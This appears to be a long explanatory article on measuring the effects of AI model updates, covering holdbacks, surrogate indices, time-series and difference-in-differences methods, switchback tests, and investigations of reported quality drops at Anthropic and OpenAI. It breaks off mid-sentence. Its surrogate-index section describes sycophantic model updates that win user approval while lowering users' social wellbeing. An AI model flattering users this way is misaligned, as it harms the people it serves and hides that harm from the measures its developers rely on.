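A holdback extends an A/B test beyond the release by leaving a small random group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Sigerson and colleagues describe one at Facebook, where a random group got a feed with fewer of the signals that demote clickbait and other low-quality content. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A one-month test would have favoured the feed with weaker quality controls.

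Holdbacks also help detect rare harms. Once almost everyone has the update, the estimate for the new version is very precise, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdback. Detecting a 10% relative rise from a rate of 0.07% then requires about 1.1 million people in the holdback, which is 0.14% of 800 million users. Detecting a doubling requires about 11,000 people.

Usage records alone would miss much of the late harm. Someone who goes into hospital may stop using the chatbot, and in the records this looks the same as losing interest. The company therefore needs to survey random samples of both groups, including people who have stopped using it.

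Holdbacks, like other long tests, are expensive, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies stop experiments early when the effects are very large, which leaves little long-term data on the updates that looked worst at the start.

An option that takes fewer resources is to give both groups the same version when the test ends and keep following them, as Google did to study ad blindness. If both get the update, this can reveal lasting harm from having had it a month earlier, but not harm that takes several months of use to develop, because by then both groups will have used the update for months.

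### Predicting late outcomes from early measures

A company that can't wait for the late outcome can try to predict it from surrogates, which are early measures that stand in for it. The method of Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combines several surrogates into one prediction:

1. Find older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and each user's background.
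2. Run the new A/B test long enough to collect the early measures in both arms.
3. Predict each user's late outcome, and subtract the control arm's average prediction from the new arm's.

In the simplest version, this amounts to

predicted late effect = b₁ × effect on measure 1 + b₂ × effect on measure 2 + …,

where each b shows how strongly that measure predicted the late outcome in the older records.

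Athey and colleagues tried the method on nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme. Their estimate from the first year and a half was close to the programme's long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from all nine years.

The method needs comparable arms, which random assignment provides. It also needs the early measures to predict the late outcome as well in the new test as they did in the older records. The key assumption, called surrogacy, is

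W ⊥ Y | S, X.

Here W is the version a user got, Y the late outcome, S the early measures and X the user's background. The formula means that once you know S and X, also knowing W doesn't help you predict Y. For this to hold, the update must affect the late outcome only through the early measures. A company usually can't check this, because the older records don't include the update and the new test doesn't yet include the late outcome.

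Sycophancy can break the assumption. Suppose that in the older records, each extra point of approval went with 0.5 points more wellbeing six months later, because useful answers raised both. A sycophantic update raises approval by 4 points, so the index predicts a gain of 2 points. But the update also makes conversations with friends less satisfying, which lowers wellbeing by 3 points and never shows up in approval. The true effect is

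0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 point.

Approval won through flattery may also bring none of the usual benefit. Wellbeing would then fall by the full 3 points.

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a sycophantic AI can do harm that is hidden by how helpful users find it. Participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful, but they also reported lower social satisfaction. The researchers linked this lower satisfaction to how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people around them did, rather than to how understood the AI alone made them feel. An ordinary chatbot can't track this comparison because it doesn't record how well its users' friends understand them.

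Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If clicks predicted purchases when the ads were informative, an index based on clicks will overrate clickbait. They suggest adding measures, such as time spent on the seller's website. A chatbot company could add the rate of flattering answers and a survey about users' relationships, but it can't measure a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

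Even without sycophancy, model updates fit the assumption poorly because they are permanent. A user still talks to the new version in the fourth month, and those conversations can affect wellbeing without changing anything the company measured in the first week. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) addresses this by predicting each period from the one before it. This method helps only if the early measures capture what matters in each step.

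The older records can mislead too. People with more free time may use a product more now and also be more likely to keep using it, even if heavier use doesn't cause them to stay. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on such records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Surrogates have worked better for ordinary product decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of tests at Netflix, concludes that faster testing can be worth some loss of reliability. But a method that predicts whether people will keep watching films may not predict whether they will become isolated. Sigerson and colleagues argue that a company can't validate a surrogate without some long experiments, and that a surrogate validated on one kind of change may fail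 on another. A chatbot company would need a few long holdbacks on changes to its model's personality before it could trust an index for such changes.

### Keeping users on a version suspected of harm

Holdbacks raise an ethical problem when the company believes the old version is worse. Suppose OpenAI had kept 1.1 million people on the old GPT-5 after its October 2025 mental-health update. Each week, about 770 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and they would have been answered by a version that had done far worse than the new one on OpenAI's fixed test.

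One objection is that users of a commercial product usually haven't agreed to this risk. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues gave informed consent, and the researchers had ethics approval and monitored participants' welfare throughout. OpenAI also had good evidence already that the new answers were better, so a more precise estimate would have helped little for the people who had to wait for those answers.

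A holdback is useful because suspicions about an update can be wrong. Without a comparison group, a well-meant update might harm people for years without anyone noticing, and it would reach every user rather than 0.14% of them. Medical researchers generally consider a randomised trial acceptable when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. By that standard, a company could justify withholding a warmer writing style with unknown long-term effects from some users, but probably not withholding clearly better answers from people in crisis.

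In 2020, OpenAI employees disagreed over Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Some, including the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, thought it too risky for vulnerable users. Krueger later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Others argued that adults should be free to choose. That argument supports tests that people knowingly join, but it is weaker when a test assigns people without asking or when illness affects their judgement.

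One compromise is to use a detector to find conversations with signs of a crisis and send them to the safer model in both arms of the test. This protects the people the detector finds, but the test can no longer measure how the update affects them.

A stopping rule specifies in advance when a suspected harm will pause or end a test. Suppose the two arms are the same size and clinicians confirm each crisis without knowing which version the user had. The team pauses the test as soon as the new arm has six more confirmed cases than the old one. Within the first 14 cases across both arms, this rule would pause tests for 12% of updates that don't change the crisis rate and 52% of those that double it. Pausing at a difference of four cases would raise these figures to 30% and 75%.

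A missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm, which favors the lower threshold, but a false alarm can also do harm if it delays the replacement of a more dangerous old version. Experts judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in mental-health conversations, and a false alarm from a sensitive rule might have delayed it. The lower threshold is easier to defend if a pause only stops new users from joining while the team reads the transcripts and replays them with both versions. If the team moves everyone to one version at the first alarm, it loses the control arm it could have used to check whether the alarm was false.

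## Estimating the effect when every user got the update

A company can't always keep a control arm. If an update stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, everyone may need it within hours. A business that builds on another firm's model can't test the old version once the supplier withdraws it. Some small teams lack the software to run two versions at once.

Low traffic alone is a weaker reason to skip an A/B test. Suppose a service gets 10,000 ratings a week. A before-and-after comparison over two weeks compares 10,000 ratings of the old version with 10,000 of the new one. An A/B test that split users evenly over the same two weeks would collect as many ratings of each, and any changes between the weeks would affect both versions. Having few customers is a more serious problem. If a product has eight client companies, random assignment could easily put the two largest in the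 same group.

Without a control arm, the team needs another estimate of the counterfactual, and the best method depends on what it still has.

| What the team has | Method | Where the counterfactual comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A long record from before the update | Interrupted time series | The old trend and seasonal pattern, extended |
| A group still waiting for the update | Difference-in-differences | The change in the waiting group |
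| Several unaffected groups or measures | Synthetic control or Bayesian forecast | A weighted combination of them |
| Both versions, but no way to split users | Switchback test | Other hours, when everyone has the old version |

### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series estimates the trend and seasonal pattern from before the update and extends them past the release date. The difference between this projection and what actually happened is the estimated effect. For a chatbot's daily approval rate, the regression is

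Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ + Sₜ + εₜ.

Yₜ is approval on day t, T₀ is the release day, and Xₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the daily trend before the update, β₂ the jump at release and β₃ the change in the trend. Sₜ is the seasonal part, with a term for each day of the week and, if the record is long enough, sine and cosine waves for the yearly cycle. εₜ is the remaining variation. The estimated effect d days after release is β₂ + β₃d.

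Suppose approval was already rising by 0.05 points a day. Comparing the 60 days before the release with the 60 days after would show a gain of 3 points even if the update did nothing. In the regression, β₁ accounts for that gain. If the other estimates are β₂ = 1.5 and β₃ = −0.05, the update added 1.5 points at first, its effect fell to zero by day 30, and approval after that was lower than it would have been without the update.

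The meaning of β₂ depends on how the β₃ term is written. A widely used tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, originally printed the term as β₃tXₜ, which makes β₂ the jump projected back to day 0 rather than the jump at release. If the release in the example came on day 100, the software would report a β₂ of 6.5 points instead of 1.5 for the same data. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected the formula in a corrigendum.

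The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. A regression on 59 months of hospital records showed an 11% drop in admissions for acute heart problems, and adjusting for season barely changed the result. The method works here because the ban began on a single day and passive smoking affects the heart quickly. The method would suit an update that reached everyone overnight better than one that spread over a month.

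The method assumes that the old pattern would have continued and that nothing else changed the measure at the same time. The team can test the first assumption by running the regression with made-up release dates from earlier months. If the regression often shows "effects" on those dates, it can show a false effect on the real date too. To test the second assumption, the team can check a measure that the update couldn't have affected, such as failed logins. If that measure also jumped on the release day, something other than the update probably caused the jump.

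Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in trend or both. An analyst who tries all three after seeing the data is more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect.

### Why correlated days make the error bars too narrow

Ordinary regression treats each day's deviation from the trend as a new piece of information. But a news story or a rival's launch can raise or lower approval for a week, so neighbouring days tend to deviate in the same direction. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. A common model of it is

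εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where ρ is the correlation between one day's deviation and the next, and wₜ is new chance variation. Over a long period, the variance of an average is then larger than the ordinary formula assumes by a factor of about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3. Thirty days then contain about as much information as ten independent ones, and the error bars should be 1.7 times as wide. Collecting more ratings each day doesn't solve this, because all of that day's users share the deviation.

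Correcting for autocorrelation can change the conclusion. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) analysed 155 months of hospital admissions for childhood pneumonia in Kenya, before and after a vaccine was introduced. Ordinary regression estimated a fall of 27%, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 39.8%. The Prais-Winsten correction left the estimate almost the same but widened the interval to include zero, from a 2.2% rise to a 47.0% fall. Two other standard corrections gave intervals that excluded zero.

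Even corrected intervals are often too narrow. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated 800 scenarios with 6 to 100 data points. Every method they tried underestimated the autocorrelation. The Durbin-Watson test, the usual test for autocorrelation, worked poorly unless the series was long and the correlation strong. So if a team has two weeks of data on each side of a release and the test finds no autocorrelation, that doesn't prove its days are independent.

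### Comparing with a region that is still waiting

If an update reaches one region before another, the team can subtract the change in the waiting region from the change in the updated one. This is called difference-in-differences. Suppose approval changes as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated region | 78.0% | 81.0% | +3.0 |
| Waiting region | 77.0% | 81.5% | +4.5 |

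effect = (81 − 78) − (81.5 − 77) = −1.5 points.

The update probably lowered approval, even though a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 3 points. Approval rose by 4.5 points where nobody had the update, which suggests that the updated region would have reached 82.5% without it.

The two regions don't need to start at the same level, but they would have to change by the same amount without the update. This assumption is called parallel trends. With Y(0) again standing for the outcome without the update, it says that

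Y(0, after) − Y(0, before) is the same in both regions.

The team can't check this directly because it can't observe Y(0, after) in the updated region, but it can check whether the gap between the regions was steady before the release. In the example, the updated region was 1 point ahead before the release and half a point behind afterwards. If the "after" figures come three weeks later and the gap had already been moving in that direction by half a point a week, the earlier drift accounts for the whole 1.5-point change.

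A gap that was steady in the past may not stay steady. School holidays may start in only one region, or a local rival may launch a product. The update can also affect the waiting region indirectly, for instance by slowing shared servers, and the comparison will then miss that part of the harm.

The margin of error should account for more than the number of ratings. A million ratings in each region would measure the four percentages almost perfectly, but there would still be only two regions. The team should check how much the gap between the regions usually changes over three weeks when neither gets an update. If it often changes by a point or two, the estimate of −1.5 points is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

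Many AI rollouts leave too little time for this method. The steps in the GPT-6 rollout, for example, were planned only a day apart. A company that can't randomise users could make the comparison much more useful by updating many regions in random order, with several weeks between steps.

### Why early adopters are a poor comparison group

A company can't analyze a staged rollout of a mobile app as an A/B test, even though the two look similar, because it can't compare the groups as assigned. *Causal inference from observational data* (2019), a paper from LinkedIn, explains that the app stores let a company offer a new version to a small share of users with automatic updates, but don't tell the company which users were eligible. The company can't work this out from who has the new version, because new users get it immediately and existing users can install it themselves. LinkedIn turned to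 methods that Ya Xu and Nanyu Chen had described in 2016 for estimating effects without random assignment.

People who update early tend to differ from those who don't. At the streaming site Twitch, Weber (2017) found that users who received a new app version in a staged rollout had been more active than other users before it arrived. An analyst who compared the groups only after the release would have mistaken this earlier difference for an effect of the new version.

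Suppose early adopters opened an app 12 times a week before a release and 12.6 times after it, while everyone else went from 8 to 8.4. The gap between the groups was 4 visits a week before the release and 4.2 after it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the earlier gap from the later one, which reduces the apparent effect to 0.2 visits a week.

Even this estimate can be too high, because using an app more can make people more likely to get the update. A student who starts using a tutoring app every day before an exam is more likely to get the new version that week than someone who doesn't open the app. The student's use would have risen without the update, so the trends aren't parallel. The same problem affects comparisons between people who choose a new chatbot model from a menu and people who stay with the old one.

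LinkedIn's inventors proposed two remedies in patent applications. One, *Model-Based Matching for Removing Selection Bias in Quasi-Experimental Testing of Mobile Applications* (2017), uses a statistical model to match people who have updated with similar people who haven't, then compares the two groups. This helps only if the company's records contain the characteristics that matter.

The other remedy is to measure the remaining bias and subtract it. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2017), in *Model Validation And Bias Removal In Quasi-experimental Testing Of Mobile Applications*, run the statistical model on two practically identical app versions, so any effect it estimates must be an error. If the model estimates a 2% gain from a release that changed nothing and a 3% gain from a real update, the corrected estimate is about 1%. This assumes that the same kinds of people adopt both releases early,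 but a heavily advertised update might attract different people.

Nextdoor's *Catching Anomalies Early in Mobile App Releases* explains why companies still want to use data from early adopters. If a faulty release makes people open the neighbourhood app 5% less often, total opens fall by only 0.05% when 1% of users have the release. Nobody would notice so small a drop in the weekly totals until the release had reached everyone. Nextdoor therefore tries to estimate how much early adopters' activity differs from what it would have been without the new version.

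### Combining several comparison groups

One waiting region may be a poor match for the updated one, but a mixture of several may be better. A synthetic control chooses weights so that the mixture follows the updated region as closely as possible before the release, and uses the same weights afterwards:

predicted Y(0, t) = w₁ × region 1 + w₂ × region 2 + …

In the standard version, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the best match for an updated country is 70% of one neighbour and 30% of another. After the release, approval is 80% in the first neighbour and 84% in the second, so the prediction for the updated country is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 84 = 81.2%. If its actual approval is 80.5%, the estimated effect is −0.7 percentage points.

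A poor match before the release is the clearest warning sign. The team can also repeat the calculation for each comparison country as if it had received the update. If several of them show gaps as large as 0.7 points, the gap for the real update is not unusual.

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a more flexible method at Google. In a simple form, it predicts the measure as

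yₜ = μₜ + seasonₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + εₜ, with μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ.

Each x is a series that the update shouldn't affect, such as use of another product or searches related to the industry. The level μ can drift each day by a small random amount η, whereas a basic interrupted time series assumes a straight line. The method uses the period before the release to estimate which series are useful, averaging over many possible choices. It then forecasts the weeks after the release and subtracts the forecast from the actual figures. Because the drift accumulates, the error bars widen with time.

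The comparison series must keep the same relationship to the measure after the release as before it, and the update must not affect them. If an advertising campaign in one country also raises sales in a neighbouring one, using the neighbour as a control makes the campaign look less effective than it was. Using a rival's traffic as a control for a chatbot's could cause the opposite error. If a bad update sends users to the rival, the forecast of the chatbot's traffic rises while its actual traffic falls, and the harm looks larger than it is.

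The method can easily miss small effects. In simulations by Brodersen and colleagues, it failed to detect increases of 1% or less about 90% of the time, although it usually found increases of 25%. Estimates also became much less reliable when the relationship between the series changed partway through, as it might if a competitor entered the market.

### Switching everyone back and forth

A switchback test gives everyone the same version at any moment but changes the version from one block of time to the next. If the company picks each block's version at random, this is still a randomised experiment, with blocks of time instead of users as the units. Both versions must be available, so the test can't be used once a supplier has withdrawn one of them.

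*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes two main uses for switchbacks. The first is testing changes to a system whose parts affect each other, such as a ride-hailing service, where a new pricing rule for some drivers changes business for the rest. The second is testing changes to a product with very few units to assign, like the one with eight client companies. In AI services, switchbacks can keep two arms from sharing a queue, because each version handles all the traffic during its own blocks.

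The quantity to estimate is

effect = average over time of [Yₜ(new version throughout) − Yₜ(old version throughout)].

The difficulty is carryover, which occurs when one block's version still affects results in the next. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts no longer than a set time, and give the example of surge pricing, whose effects usually fade within an hour or two. A chatbot conversation that starts just before a switch would contain answers from both versions. The team can leave out the first part of each block that follows a switch. With six-hour blocks, random assignment and two hours of carryover, the version changes at half of the boundaries, so the team discards two of the six hours in half of the blocks, or a sixth of its data.

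Strict alternation is risky. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, points out that a service switching every hour would always run the same version from 8 to 9 in the morning, so the morning rush could look like an effect of that version. Choosing each block's version by coin flip avoids this. Hu instead proposes alternating the versions but drawing the length of each run at random. With a well-chosen distribution of lengths, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error in long tests by at least 32% compared with coin flips on a fixed schedule.

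Precision depends mainly on the number of blocks. Two weeks contain 56 six-hour blocks. If average approval has a standard deviation of about 2 points across blocks, the margin of error on the difference is about 1 point, no matter how many people rate answers. Shorter blocks would give more comparisons but lose more data to carryover.

A team can check whether the blocks are long enough by testing whether the previous block's version still affects results after a given time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops tests for this carryover that give a minimum for how long it lasts. Some effects of a chatbot update last too long for any practical block, because saved memories, new habits and decisions to leave can affect results for weeks. A switchback is therefore better for measuring speed, errors or approval of single answers than for measuring return rates.

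### How close the estimates come to randomised trials

Researchers can check these methods by applying them to a randomised trial while ignoring its control arm, then comparing the result with the estimate from the full trial.

Brodersen and colleagues checked a Bayesian forecast against a randomized trial of a six-week Google advertising campaign, which ran in 95 of 190 US regions chosen at random. The trial had found 84,700 extra clicks. The forecast, which used only industry-related searches as comparison series, estimated 85,900, an error of about 1%. The same analysis correctly found no significant effect in regions without the campaign.

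The paper concludes that the method "effectively obviated the need" for the trial, but one success isn't strong evidence that the method is reliable. The conditions were favourable because the treated regions were chosen at random and the effect was large, at about 21%. The forecast's interval ran from 12% to 30%, compared with 19% to 22% for the trial. With an interval that wide, the method could not have distinguished an update that raised usage by 3% from one that had no effect.

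The largest checks are of a different method, which compares people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 randomised trials on Facebook. They ignored each control group and tried to estimate the effect from the test group alone, using matching or statistical adjustment. The table shows the lift in purchases, meaning the percentage increase the ads caused among people who saw them. The adjusted estimates use the richest data available.

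| Trial | True lift | Simple comparison | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −14% to −12% |

In Study 4, one of the five adjusted estimates, 74%, was almost exactly right, but an advertiser without the trial couldn't have known which one to believe. In 7 of the 14 trials that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

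The usual warning sign didn't appear either, because after matching, people who had seen the ads closely resembled those who hadn't on the characteristics the researchers could measure. The groups still differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, including some of the information Facebook's system uses to pick the people most likely to buy. In Study 9, the missing information would have had to be 5 to 10 times as informative as everything the researchers had.

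More data and better algorithms haven't solved the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) examined 663 Facebook trials using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The median true lift was 28% for early steps such as viewing a page, 19% for intermediate ones such as adding an item to a basket, and 6% for final ones such as purchases. The median errors in the estimates were 115, 107 and 62 percentage points, respectively. An earlier draft (2022) reports that errors were smaller for ads aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

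Neither study tested interrupted time series or difference-in-differences, so these results don't show how well those methods would work. The results apply most directly to comparisons in which users or software choose who gets which version. A model router closely resembles Facebook's ad system. If the router sends the hardest questions to a reasoning model, that model may get lower approval than the fast one even if it would do better on every question. Adjusting for question length and topic would remove only part of the bias.

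An update that reaches a whole region at once involves less selection of this kind, so the errors may be smaller. But model updates also tend to have smaller effects than a successful advertising campaign, and a two-point error can make a one-point gain look like a loss.

Comparable published checks on AI model updates are hard to find. A company that has run A/B tests in the past can make its own:

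1. Take a finished A/B test and set aside the control arm's results.
2. Estimate the effect with the substitute method, using the new arm's records from before and during the test.
3. Compare the estimate with the A/B result, and repeat this for as many past tests as possible.

Suppose the substitute estimates overstate an update's benefit by 0.8 points on average compared with the A/B results, and these errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. For the next update without a control arm, the team should subtract 0.8 points from the estimate and allow a margin of about 2.4 points either way. An apparent gain of 2 points would be inconclusive, while an apparent loss of 6 points would be strong evidence of harm. The margin may still be too small for an urgent fix, because companies usually release those in unusual weeks and run their A/B tests in ordinary ones.

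## Investigating complaints of a worse model and rolling back

A user of OpenAI's coding agent wrote in the developer forum thread *Unexpected Automatic Reset Usage in Codex* that "a few months ago, Codex was much better." This comparison relies on one person's memory and tasks. Quality may have dropped, but the user may also have come to expect more, moved on to harder tasks, or started looking for faults after reading other people's complaints.

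The number of complaints depends on how many people have problems and on how many of those people speak up:

complaints = users × share who have a problem × share of those who post about it.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Each day 1% of them have a problem, and 1% of those post about it, which makes 100 complaints. If a popular thread raises the share who post to 3%, complaints triple with no change in the model. A bug that doubles the share of users who have a problem would only double complaints, so a team that went by volume would worry more about the thread than about the bug.

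Harder tasks could realistically explain some complaints. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, from what similar freelance jobs pay, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. Value isn't the same as difficulty, but people who hand over bigger jobs will probably see more failures. Even when tasks have changed, the software may also be at fault, as it was when people complained about Claude Code in the last two months of that period.

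### Three serving bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. The company couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the serving software, not to the models' weights.

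| Bug | Models and dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for a coming version that could read much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | A speed optimisation sometimes made very unlikely tokens (words or parts of words) likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer |
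| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, about 26 August–5 September; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | New code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's chips, which could discard the most likely token |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

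A small share of bad requests barely changes an average. Suppose a task succeeds 80% of the time on the right server and 40% of the time on the wrong one. Then

fall in the average = share misrouted × (80 − 40) points.

The average falls by 0.32 points at 0.8% and by 6.4 points at 16%. By the earlier sample-size formula, a team would need about 250,000 test tasks per version to detect the smaller fall and about 625 to detect the larger one. If it tested each type of server separately, it could detect the 40-point difference with about 20 tasks per type.

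Some users were much worse off than average. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. In the example, such a user's success rate would fall by nearly the full 40 points, while the company's dashboard showed a dip of a third of a point. These users' complaints would have been better evidence of a fault than the dashboard.

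Anthropic gave several reasons why its checks had failed. Its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the faults. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. On Amazon's cloud service, for example, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with a routine change made that day.

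The compiler fault was even harder to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt might fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs. On 2 September, it rolled back the optimisation that had corrupted output. Two days later, it corrected the routing and rolled back the new token-selection code for Haiku 3.5. It rolled back that code for Opus 3 on 12 September. The routing fix didn't reach every cloud platform until 18 September, according to FAUN.dev's timeline.

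Many users had suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening the model at busy times to save money. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can find it hard to tell deliberate weakening from a bug, because a bug in load-balancing software may also have more effect at some hours than at others.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

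Six months later Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code. It traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. The serving software was sound this time, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic knew about the loss of quality but misjudged how much users would mind it. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find and change, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the decision.

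The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without its reasons for what it had already done, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions probably also made people reach their usage limits faster, since the servers could no longer reuse text they had already processed.

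This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while, and two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside the company. The other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and released the fix on 10 April. Afterwards they had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

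The last change came out with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and repeating a broader set of evaluations. Scores on one evaluation were 3% lower with the limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

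The 3% drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the engineers made many comparisons, though its appearance in both models strengthens it. Removing one sentence had little downside, so Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days and affected different sessions, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active for people with up-to-date software. If complaints stayed just as high that week, then lingering distrust or some other cause was adding to them. Anthropic published no daily counts of complaints, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

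The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A dispute in 2023 showed how a real change in a model can look like a much larger loss of ability. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both through its API, so the researchers knew which version had answered. In the paper's first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

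Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. The model's usual guess had changed, and neither version was good at the task. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the answers with the marks included, which made working programs fail.

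The reply doesn't refute the whole finding. A later version of the paper added composite numbers and still reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. This was partly because the June model was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. At programming, however, the June model did better than the March model once the formatting marks were removed.

The formatting marks broke products that ran GPT-4's code automatically, regardless of the model's ability. Whether the model has lost ability matters more for choosing a fix. If a different prompt restores the old performance, the model still has the ability, and the company may only need to adjust the system prompt or warn developers. If no reasonable prompt restores it, the team should suspect the weights or the serving software.

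Users can also dislike a model that is more capable than the one it replaced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Feedback was mostly negative. This update would look like a clear improvement on a benchmark of hard problems but like a quality drop in a count of complaints.

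### Weaker evidence: BridgeBench and GPT-6 Astra

During the April 2026 complaints about Claude, the team behind the BridgeBench benchmark said it had proof that the model had become worse. BeInCrypto reported the team's claim that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen within a week from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. MEXC and Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* reports that on the six tasks in both runs, the score fell by only about two points, to 85.4. Most of the apparent fall therefore came from the 24 new tasks, and a two-point difference on six tasks could easily be chance.

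Changes in display can also make users think a model has become worse. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped showing Claude's reasoning in Claude Code by default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, responded to one user's detailed analysis by saying that this change hid the reasoning without reducing it. Anyone who judged the model's effort by the text on the screen would have thought it had stopped reasoning. Anthropic did lower the default effort a month later, so the suspicion of reduced effort was correct only for that later change.

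The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are harder to judge. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September, gave the model 61 points on a general intelligence index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored two points higher than Sol on a coding agent index. It cost 2.5 times as much per token, which may have led some buyers to expect a larger improvement than the scores showed.

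Within days praise had turned to complaint. On 12 September the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, who goes by Tibo, listed several faults that his team had fixed. The list appears in 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report:

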